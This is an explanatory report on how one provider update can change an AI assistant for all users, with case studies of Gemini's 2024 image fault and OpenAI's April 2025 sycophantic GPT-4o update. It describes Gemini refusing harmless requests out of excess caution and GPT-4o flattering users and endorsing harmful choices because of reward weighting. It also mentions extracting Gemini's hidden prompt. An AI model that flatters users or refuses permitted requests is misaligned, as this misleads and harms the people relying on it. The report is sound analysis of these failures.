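# Episodes where one update changed an AI assistant's behaviour for all users at once

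## How one change reaches every user of an AI assistant

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude or xAI's Grok, is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. People use each assistant over the internet, through a shared system run by the company behind it (the provider). If the provider alters that system, the assistant may begin to flatter more, refuse more or answer more briefly, and users around the world will see the new behaviour in the same week. Such an alteration is a *uniform change* if it shifts the assistant's behaviour in the same direction in all or most conversations.

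The number of people such a change can reach has grown quickly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (spring 2025) put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) gives a "collective" figure of 1.2 billion a week, which may include products besides ChatGPT. Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced in October 2026 that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, because someone who opens an app once a month counts towards a monthly total but not towards most weekly ones.

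### Why strangers share one model

An assistant uses a model to compose its answers. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are fixed in advance by training. Providers load identical copies of these weights onto many servers and send each message to a server with room for it. The main difference between users is the text sent with each message, which includes the conversation so far, notes from earlier chats and the user's own instructions. Nothing a user types changes the weights during the conversation. Because users share the same weights, a provider that replaces them changes the model for everyone.

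A provider can change an AI assistant by altering just one of its parts: the model's weights, the system prompt, the surrounding code, the serving settings or the product defaults. The system prompt is text that the model reads before every conversation. The serving settings control how servers run the model, and the product defaults determine what users get if they don't choose anything.

### Five places to make a change

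Changing the weights means more training. A new model first learns from a large amount of text, then goes through post-training, which shapes its tone and behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does post-training. It first trains the model on example answers written by people or other models. It then has the model write responses to a prompt and rates them with several reward signals, which are scores for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Finally, it adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

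A good deal depends on how much each signal counts. Suppose a company scores answers only on accuracy and brevity. A careful answer gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for brevity, while a breezy one gets 0.7 and 0.9. If accuracy makes up 80 per cent of the total, the careful answer wins by 0.80 to 0.74. If the company cuts accuracy's share to 60 per cent, the breezy answer wins by 0.78 to 0.70. Training would then make the model breezier, even though no one had written an instruction to be less careful. The change would quite possibly extend to subjects that nobody scored, because the same weights produce all the model's answers.

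New model weights take a long time to prepare but can reach users quickly. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT‑4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name. It began rolling out the April 2025 update on a Thursday and finished the next day. Returning everyone to the earlier version took around 24 hours, partly because replacing a model across so many servers can itself cause faults.

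The system prompt is much quicker to change, since it requires no training. A provider can put an edit into use within minutes and remove it just as fast. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps use a system prompt at the start of every conversation to supply current information and encourage certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic revises this prompt from time to time. In January 2026, OpenAI changed a system prompt to make the default personality of GPT‑5.2 Instant more conversational; its *Model Release Notes* list this as a "Personality System Prompt Update". A prompt change can also serve as a stopgap when the problem is in the weights. In April 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's prompt late on a Sunday night and began restoring the old weights on the Monday. The new prompt could soften the unwanted behaviour, but the tendency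 remained in the weights until OpenAI replaced them.

The sooner somebody suspects a bad line in a prompt, the sooner it can be removed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives an example from April 2026. The company told the model in Claude Code, its programming assistant, to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Broader tests later showed a 3 per cent drop on one measure of performance, and Anthropic withdrew the line four days after releasing it.

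The code around the model determines what text the model receives, which tools it can use and, in some products, which model answers. ChatGPT has a router, a program that directs each message to one of several models. In 2025 OpenAI used it to send sensitive parts of conversations, such as signs of acute distress, to models that reason at length before answering. In October it began sending many of those messages to an updated version of its faster model instead, so users could get an answer from a different model without having changed anything themselves. Code can also change behaviour by accident. Anthropic once meant to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. A code change affects everyone whose use of the product triggers it. The company can release a corrected version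 promptly once it finds the mistake, although finding this bug took over a week.

Serving settings control how the trained model runs, including which servers handle which requests, how the chips pick each next word, and how long the model may reason. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the reasoning time behind two of ChatGPT's speed settings because it had found that users preferred faster replies. It also shortened a third, the "Extended" setting, by mistake. Such changes take effect quickly and are easy to reverse, but OpenAI did not restore this setting until 4 February, 25 days later. Serving faults often reach fewer users than new weights or a new prompt. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* describes errors that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on three makes of chip, so a fault on one does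 not affect the others, and a routing error affected 16 per cent of requests to one model in its worst hour.

Finally, a company can change the product defaults, which apply to every user who hasn't chosen something else. The most important default is the model itself. In May 2026 OpenAI made GPT‑5.5 Instant the default for all ChatGPT users, while paying users could keep the previous model for three months, as Axios reported in *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). From 9 October 2026 Google limited free Gemini accounts to Flash-Lite, removing the Flash and Pro models, according to Rijo. A company can change a default as quickly as a setting, and can reverse the change just as quickly.

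Changing a default setting can affect nearly as many users as changing the model if most people leave the setting alone, as happened with Claude Code. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce long waits. Users complained that it felt less intelligent, so the company added startup notices and a selector to show that they could raise the level again. Most stayed on medium, and Anthropic reversed the decision about five weeks after making it.

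### From trial to full release

Providers usually test a retrained model before releasing it to everyone. Staff usually begin by putting a fixed set of questions to the old and new versions and comparing the scores. Employees then use the new version themselves and look for anything that feels wrong. Next comes an A/B test, in which a small share of users gets the new version and the provider compares their responses with everyone else's. OpenAI, for instance, looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers side by side, and patterns of use. If the results are good, the provider releases the change to a growing share of users (a staged rollout) until everybody has it. It can return users to the earlier version at any point (a rollback).

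Each step can miss things. Fixed questions catch only the faults somebody thought to ask about. Employees may not be using the same version as the public. After the Claude Code problems, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build. An A/B test can show that people like a new version without showing whether its answers are good for them. A staged rollout helps only if there is time to notice trouble between stages, so Anthropic also promised "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before it goes further.

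Monitoring after release sometimes catches problems that earlier steps missed. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. The company had wanted to improve response length, but its automated tools detected a rise in content flags, which mark possibly unacceptable material.

"At once" here means within hours or days. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that GPT‑6 started to reach paying subscribers worldwide on 7 October 2026 and users of the free and cheapest plans from the following day. Most paid plans received a model called GPT‑6 Sol, and the others received GPT‑6 Luna. "Every user" often means every user of one plan or one model. An update can also change conversations already under way. When OpenAI retired its GPT‑5.1 models in March 2026, old chats continued with a newer model.

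### Who escapes a change

Software developers are the largest partial exception. Their programs send requests to a model through an API (application programming interface), and they can usually pin a version, which means specifying exactly which one to use. This lets them keep using that version after the provider's own app has moved to another. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, for example, list a model released in November 2026 under the identifier claude-fable-5-2. Anthropic also states that updates to its app's system prompt do not apply to the API. When OpenAI removed GPT‑4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it left the API unchanged for the time being.

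This protection is incomplete because some updates go to both channels, as OpenAI's revision of GPT‑5.5 Instant did in May 2026. Pinning a version also doesn't prevent faults in the servers that run it, and one of the faults InfoQ described came from misconfigured Claude API servers.

People who run downloaded weights on their own machines are further out of reach. In August 2025 OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for teams that want to run and customise a model themselves. The company cannot alter a copy that someone has already downloaded, so a fault stays until the owner installs something better.

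Ordinary users can only partly protect themselves from such changes. ChatGPT lets them write custom instructions ("be brief", "challenge my reasoning") and choose among several styles. The model processes these along with the provider's prompt, using whichever weights the provider has currently deployed. If an update makes the model more flattering, a user who has asked for blunt criticism may notice the change less than others do, but is still using the updated model.

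### What does not count

An outage also affects many people at once, but it stops the service without changing the assistant's behaviour. On 14 December 2025, a network error at Anthropic kept many requests from completing for 78 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025). Anyone affected could see that something had broken. When an update changes the assistant's behaviour for everyone, it still answers as fluently as before, and a user may have no reason to suspect anything. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the problem with OpenAI's April 2025 update "an AI personality bug" and compared OpenAI's account of it to a good outage postmortem, the report that engineers write after a failure.

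When a provider changes an AI assistant for all users, the users don't have to do anything. By contrast, a user who tricks a model into breaking its rules changes only one conversation. Thousands of others may copy the trick, but each has to perform it themselves, and the assistant stays the same for everyone else.

A uniform change is harder to distinguish from ordinary variation. A model's wording usually depends partly on chance, so the same question asked twice can get a worse answer the second time. If an update raised the share of conversations in which an assistant endorses a foolish plan from 1 in 100 to 5 in 100, most users would still see nothing odd, and one who did could put it down to bad luck. By the usual statistical standards, it would take nearly 300 conversations with each version to tell them apart reliably. A provider has that many within moments, but it can detect the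 change only if it measures the right thing. Even so, Anthropic found the first complaints about Claude Code hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

A bug can meet the definition, since the change need not be intentional, but it must have wide reach. This excludes the 2025 routing error, which affected 16 per cent of one model's requests. It probably also excludes OpenAI's mistake with the "Extended" setting, which affected only the people who had selected it. Both cases are borderline, though, because they arose in the same way as larger ones, and a provider investigating a complaint may not know at first how many of its users share it.

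## Gemini's images of people, February 2024

At the beginning of February 2024 Google added an image generator to the Gemini app, formerly called Bard. About three weeks later Google switched off pictures of people, because Gemini had been drawing historical figures with the wrong race or sex and refusing requests for pictures of white people. The feature was new, so Google had not changed an established behaviour, but the fault was as widespread as one caused by a uniform change because the same tuning affected every request for a person. *Google gemini ai photos people pause*, Techyes' copy of a report by The Verge, includes Google's confirmation that the generator worked in English around the world, except in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom.

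### From launch to pause

About two weeks before the pause, Peter Gostev, an AI expert, posted a prompt on LinkedIn that made Gemini print the instructions behind its images, according to Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*. Gostev noticed that Gemini was adding ethnicities to what users had typed.

The complaints spread on Wednesday 21 February. People on social media began posting Gemini's pictures of America's Founding Fathers as people of colour (Morris, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, 2024). One user found that asking for more historical accuracy made the pictures less accurate. Gemini also produced images of a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era (MPR News, *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results 'offended our users'*, 2024). Google announced the pause on Thursday morning.

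Gemini also refused some requests. Fox reporters asked it several times for a picture of a white person, and each time it replied that such a picture "reinforces harmful stereotypes", according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* reports that Gemini did agree to celebrate the achievements of Asians, and that it drew a Black family after telling a user it could not specify race when asked for a white one.

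### Why a provider rewrites requests

An image model learns from captioned pictures and tends to repeat the patterns in them. If most of the doctors in its training pictures are men, it will generally draw a man when asked for a doctor, as New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) explained. According to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, early users of OpenAI's DALL-E 2 usually got white men when they asked for CEOs and Black men when they asked for an "angry man".

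The tendency is easy to see when a tool returns several pictures at once. Suppose a model draws doctors as men 80 per cent of the time. A user who asks for four pictures of a doctor will get four men about 41 per cent of the time and two or more women about 18 per cent of the time.

A provider can correct this by training the model on more varied pictures or by tuning the finished model to vary the people it draws. It can also leave the image model's weights unchanged and have other software, often a language model, rewrite each request first. The change is then in the code or the system prompt. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* gives a practical reason to vary the people, besides the gaps in the training data. The assistant often has no information about who is asking or what sort of person they have in mind, so a varied set is more likely to contain a picture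 they want.

If a user types "a football player", the software detects that the prompt mentions a person without stating their race or sex. It then sends the image model four versions of the prompt, such as "a Black woman playing football" and "a South Asian man playing football". None of the resulting images contradicts the request, and the user can pick one.

Now the user types "a Viking warrior". This request doesn't mention race or sex either, so the software treats it in the same way, and the image model receives "a South Asian woman, a Viking warrior" and draws that. The mistake is that the software decides when to add something by checking whether certain words are missing, although "Viking" already conveys most of the same information. A better rule would leave alone any request in which a name, date or place already determines those details, and applying it takes some knowledge of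 history.

This kind of fault is obvious to anyone whose request triggers it. If the software picks one of four descriptions at random for each picture, and only one of them suits a Viking, all four pictures in a set will be right only once in 256 attempts on average. People who asked only for football players would not have noticed a problem, but a few screenshots from other users were enough to expose it.

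### The precedent of DALL-E 2

OpenAI had used this technique in July 2022, while DALL-E 2 was still in a limited preview. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a change for prompts that described a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". In the company's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. That figure measures the diversity OpenAI wanted but not historical accuracy, so a varied set of Vikings would also have scored well.

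OpenAI's announcement did not explain how the change worked, so outsiders tried to find out. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research gave DALL-E 2 an unfinished request, "a person holding a sign that says", and got a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK". Apparently the system had added the word to the end of the request, and the image model had drawn it as the sign's text. A similar request produced a sign reading "FEMALE". An OpenAI spokesperson then told New Scientist that the company modified "underspecified" prompts by adding a race and gender, with weights based on the world's population. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute objected that the secrecy made it hard for the public to judge the model's quality or the bias it had inherited.

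OpenAI later had ChatGPT rewrite users' requests for DALL-E 3, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI image generator overcompensates for racial bias, leading to historical inaccuracies* (2024). That arrangement has ended, and so has Google's from February 2024, when the Gemini app relied on a separate image model called Imagen 2. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) describes a newer design in which a model derived from Gemini 3 Flash produces both text and pictures. Such a model should be better able to depict a Viking accurately, though a provider can still give it a bad instruction.

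### What Google confirmed and what users inferred

Google published its explanation the day after the pause. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice-president, gave two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for cases that should clearly not show a range. The model had also become much more cautious "over time" than Google intended, and had refused harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive. Raghavan wrote that users who ask for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for.

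Raghavan did not mention rewriting prompts. "Tuning" could mean further training of the model, instructions to the software that prepares requests, or both. The claim that Gemini inserted ethnicities into prompts comes from users such as Gostev and from journalists who compared the results with DALL-E's. They worded it cautiously. The AI Incident Database report says Gemini "seems to" do something similar, and The Decoder says it "appears to". The inference is a good one, because the pictures look as they would if it were true. But an extracted prompt is weaker evidence than Zhang's signs, because a language model tricked into printing its instructions may make some of them up. Google also did not confirm the text, whereas OpenAI had confirmed its own practice.

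The second cause, that the model grew more cautious "over time", is harder to understand. Conversations don't alter a model's weights, so something else must have changed its behaviour. Google may have adjusted the model after launch, in which case it could have made the refusals worse while trying to fix something else. Or Raghavan may have meant the months of development before launch.

### Six months without people

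Google removed the feature's ability to generate images of people and left the rest running, rather than returning users to an earlier version. That took about a day after the complaints spread, but the repair took much longer. On 27 February Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that teams were working around the clock, and MPR News reported a pledge to relaunch "in the coming weeks".

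Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) dates the return to 28 August, just over six months after the pause. By then Google had replaced Imagen 2 with Imagen 3. This time it released the feature in stages, starting with an early English-only version for paying subscribers and business customers, and promised to add other users and languages gradually. Google's *New in Gemini* lists technical improvements, better evaluation sets, clear product principles and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Google kept some limits, including bans on photorealistic images of identifiable people and on any depiction of minors. It did not publish the new test questions or scores, so outsiders could judge the repair only by trying it.

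### An error, an ideology or a lack of testing

Google's staff presented the episode as an engineering error. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, distinguished open-ended requests, such as a person walking a dog, from historical ones, which "have more nuance to them". On this view, Google had a sound rule but applied it without regard to context. Platformer's reporter thought the refusals were probably a bug too, not a policy. Raghavan's statement that Gemini should draw a white veterinarian when asked supports that reading, since it is hard to see why Google would adopt a policy that contradicted its own stated standard.

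Others thought that Google had imposed its politics on everyone who used the product. Their best evidence is that Gemini lectured people who asked for white subjects but fulfilled requests for others, whereas refusing every request to specify race would have suggested only excessive caution. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stressed this pattern in *The Gemini Incident Continues* and added that Gemini's text model had related problems. Pichai conceded this in the memo to staff, printed in full in The Star's *Google CEO blasts 'unacceptable' Gemini image generation failure* (2024), where he addressed "text and image responses" and admitted that some had "shown bias". A rule for rewriting image requests can't account for biased text. The technology writer Ben Thompson blamed the company's culture and called for Pichai to resign, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) in *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came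 out of retirement'*. The same article linked the affair to a $90 billion selloff in the shares of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

Brin, a co-founder of Google, gave this camp some support. Speaking in San Francisco shortly after the pause, Brin said the company did not know why its model "leans left in many cases" and had not intended it to. But Brin weakened most of that support by adding that anyone who tested ChatGPT or Grok deeply would also find answers that seemed far left. If Brin is right, at least part of the cause is something the companies share, such as their training data, and Google's culture explains less than Thompson supposed. Brin offered no measurements, though, and had an obvious interest in spreading the blame.

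Brin was more definite about the image fault, which he blamed mostly on "not thorough testing". In his memo, Pichai promised better launch processes, evaluations and red-teaming, which also suggests that testing fell short. This is the most convincing explanation, because requests for popes, Vikings and Founding Fathers aren't obscure, and a tester with a list of twenty historical subjects would have found the problem in an afternoon. Google's aim was defensible. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* (2024) found that image tools tend to reproduce stereotypes. It also found that recent attempts to correct them had backfired, either by failing to produce variety or by adding it where it did not belong, so the failure looks less peculiar to Google.

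Still, the critics were right that Google had made a choice for everyone. Krawczyk said openly that Google designs its image tools to reflect its "global user base", as part of its AI principles. Testing would have caught the inaccurate images of Vikings, but it would not have settled what a person should look like when the user doesn't specify. No setting is neutral, because a company that does nothing passes on the proportions in its training pictures. The programmer John Carmack proposed that companies publish the rules they build into prompts and filters and "proudly stand behind" them. Disclosure would have let users see the rule without tricking the assistant into revealing it, though it would not have prevented the mistake.

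### Woke AI and federal contracts

Seventeen months later, on 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that appears to refer to the episode. Executive Order 14319 was published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Its first example is "one major AI model" that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. Trump did not name Google, but the description fits Gemini, and users had complained about its images of the same subjects. The second example is "another AI model" that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races. That closely matches what Fox reported about Gemini, so both examples may well describe the same product.

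The order also attributes the altered figures to training that put "DEI requirements" (diversity, equity and inclusion) ahead of accuracy. Google had admitted only to tuning Gemini to show a variety of people and overlooking cases where that was inappropriate.

Trump did not regulate the private market but required federal agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs) that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first is truth-seeking, which includes historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the second principle's transparency requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A rule like Gemini's might therefore satisfy the neutrality principle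 if the company published it, but the Viking pictures would still fail the first principle because they were historically inaccurate.

The order's leading example fits poorly with its definition of an LLM as a model that produces natural-language responses, which excludes image generators such as Imagen 2. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) addressed this gap in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance it issued on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. OMB tells agencies buying image or voice tools to follow the guidance's documentation rules "where practicable".

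The guidance is firmer for LLMs. Agencies had to put the principles into new contracts from that date. By 11 March 2026, they also had to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. They must ask every vendor for basic documents, such as the acceptable use policy and a summary of how the model works and its risks. They may also ask for system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests. OMB exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to apply the guidance to them anyway. The guidance lapses after two years unless OMB extends it. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter to apply the guidance to its own purchasing.

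The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, had more trouble turning the principles into a contract clause. Its March 2026 draft asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply. The June draft removed that phrase, as Jenner & Block pointed out in *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*, so contractors would have had to ensure compliance. Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the companies that raised objections to the draft, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

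GSA largely gave way in the final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026. It drops the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments and most mentions of the principles. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. A hidden rewrite that adds ethnicities is certainly unsolicited, but Google and its critics disagreed about whether it is ideological.

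Lawyers who had criticised the drafts were partly relieved. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University said the changes showed how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and worried that officials could use it to reject content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology expected the revised version to do much less harm than the earlier drafts, but thought an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor".

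The executive order underlying the clause remains in force, and contractors must still supply documents about the principles on request. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations, which let it act immediately, and a formal rulemaking will follow.

One provision requires a contractor to tell the government within seven days about any material change that makes a model's output materially more biased, weakens its safeguards or degrades its performance or truthfulness. But the contractor can report only what it has noticed, and Google did not acknowledge the fault in Gemini's pictures until users had been seeing them for three weeks.

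## The flattering ChatGPT update, April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it more often told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. This fault was harder to recognise from a single conversation than Gemini's inaccurate pictures of Vikings, because many of the people it affected enjoyed it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two explanations, a short one on 29 April and a fuller one on 2 May.

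### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was lavishing praise on them, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

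OpenAI spent two days watching user feedback and other early signals. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night staff changed the system prompt to soften the effect. On Monday 28 April they began returning users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours, as OpenAI later wrote. On Tuesday Altman said that the rollback was complete for free users but still under way for paying subscribers, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025).

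The update therefore ran for more than two days before OpenAI softened it, and about five days passed between the first user getting it and the last user losing it. Judging by ChatGPT's weekly audience at the time, a few hundred million people probably used it in that period. Few of them can have known anything had changed. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and, apart from Altman's post, did little to announce it.

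Over the weekend users posted screenshots of ChatGPT's replies. Fortune described one in which GPT‑4o enthusiastically encouraged a person who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". Another user asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". When a third proposed selling a "turd-on-a-stick", ChatGPT called the idea "genius", according to AInauten's *Why AI Chatbots Agree With You Even When You’re Wrong*. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that ChatGPT also reassured people who wrote that they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication.

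Screenshots can't show how common such answers were, since people post the worst ones, and the earlier version might have produced some of them too. OpenAI has not published rates for the two versions. But it accepted the complaint and said that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The software developer Simon Willison told Fortune (2025) that people might make "meaningful life decisions" based on advice that was only meant to make them feel good.

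### How user approval gained too much weight

OpenAI usually builds an update by testing many small training adjustments separately, then combining the successful ones in a single model. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

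One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The company has not disclosed what the primary signal measures or how much weight each signal had.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into the soggy cereal café, and during training the model writes a frank answer and a flattering one. The main signal gives the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering answer 0.6. The thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9, because people like encouragement. The company adds the two signals together, using a weight, *w*, to set how much the thumbs count:

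Total = main score + *w* × thumbs score

With *w* at 0.4, the frank answer wins by 1.00 to 0.96. With *w* at 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 1.14 to 1.10. The two tie at 1.05 when *w* is 0.5. Above that, the flattering answer wins even though the main signal still favours the frank one as strongly as before.

Separate tests can miss the problem, even with the same numbers. Suppose *w* starts at zero and two teams each propose a change that raises it by 0.3. With either change alone, the frank answer still scores higher, 0.95 to 0.87, so each team can truthfully report that its change is safe. When the company combines the changes, *w* becomes 0.6 and the flattering answer scores higher. Even a small difference in score can change the model's manner a great deal, because training repeats the comparison many times.

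Thumbs ratings are still useful because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people tend to rate an answer just after reading it, when they know how it makes them feel and often can't tell whether it is right. Someone who opens a café on the assistant's advice will find out months later whether the advice was good, and the rating won't reflect the result. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general danger that a model may learn to exploit "quirks in the human evaluators" so that its answers look better without being better.

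Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams examined the update's components and reached much the same conclusion, that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Because this finding also comes from OpenAI's staff, it isn't independent confirmation. The best evidence would be a comparison with a second model trained in the same way but without the thumbs signal, and OpenAI has not published one.

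It is also uncertain how new the use of thumbs data was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used the data this way before, even though it had collected it for a couple of years. But in its first explanation, OpenAI described thumbs feedback as a regular part of how it teaches its models. The company may have used the ratings before and only made them a separate signal in the April update. Willison also suspected that ChatGPT's memory feature, which lets earlier conversations influence new answers, contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

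### What the review found

The update did well in most of OpenAI's checks. Results from the company's fixed tests, which cover personality as well as subjects such as mathematics and coding, "generally looked good". OpenAI also runs safety tests that can block a launch, but these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. A model that praised a well-meaning user's foolish business plan would pass them.

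No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI already knew about the problem. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT‑4o for a while. OpenAI researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but that work had not yet led to launch tests. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

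The human testers came closest to finding the fault. Some experienced staff who tried the April model in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check" reported that it felt slightly off. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning. Engineers had created many candidate versions of GPT‑4o, picked the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tested those on some users. Four employees said that one version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. But the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, found that HH prolonged conversations too much and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel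 to discuss the sycophancy.

These accounts are hard to reconcile. If the employees are right, staff had identified the fault by name before the launch, and "slightly off" understates what they knew. OpenAI's statement could still be literally true if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal test results. In both accounts, some testers had objected, and OpenAI launched the update anyway because the users in the trial liked it.

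OpenAI has since called this "the wrong call", and Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was putting the metrics ahead of the testers' concerns. The company's rules made that outcome likely. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025) explains that concerns about a model's general behaviour and personality were not "launch-blocking", whereas a failed test for catastrophic risks would have been. The testers could complain, but the rules didn't require any particular response, and OpenAI weighed their complaints against encouraging metrics.

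### Why the A/B test could not catch it

Every measure in OpenAI's A/B test, from thumbs ratings to patterns of use, depends on whether people like the assistant. An overly flattering model will therefore score higher, and the company will read the flattery as an improvement.

In the café example, an A/B test measures only the thumbs scores, 0.9 for the flattering answer and 0.5 for the frank one. It doesn't measure the main score, so it will favour the flattering model whatever the value of *w*. Testing more people would only measure the same gap more precisely. Finding a rare harm does require a larger test, but that is a separate problem. OpenAI had in effect trained the model on thumbs data and then used more thumbs data to check whether the training had gone well.

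One reason the trial users liked HH when the public complained about it so quickly may be that the trial reported averages. The average can go up when most users slightly prefer a new version and a few detest it, but those few are the ones who post about it. Screenshots also gave people information that no trial user had. Someone who reads that their plan is brilliant may well believe it, but the compliment means much less after they have seen ChatGPT say the same about soggy cereal.

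A test for sycophancy needs a standard other than the user's approval. A tester can describe the same quarrel twice, once from each person's side, and check whether the model says each person is right. A tester can also take cases that other people have already judged and count how often the model sides with a user they considered wrong.

### What flattering answers do to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues used the second method in a large study published in *Science* in March 2026, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They tested GPT‑4o and ten other models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others on 11,587 questions and statements, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did.

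Two thousand of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues chose only cases in which the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed the writer's actions 51 per cent of the time on average. When given statements that described harmful acts, such as lying about when documents were sent, the models affirmed the acts 47 per cent of the time.

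The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Cheng and colleagues had reported two of the experiments in a preprint in October 2025. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the forum that it was wrong. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with an AI model for eight turns. The researchers had made one version of the model about as sycophantic as leading commercial systems and another non-sycophantic.

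In all three experiments, sycophantic replies made people more certain that they were in the right. Their ratings of how right they were came out 62 and 43 per cent higher in the two experiments with imagined disputes and 25 per cent higher in the one with real disputes, where the difference was about one point on a seven-point scale. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 28, 21 and 10 per cent lower, respectively. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had received non-sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received sycophantic ones.

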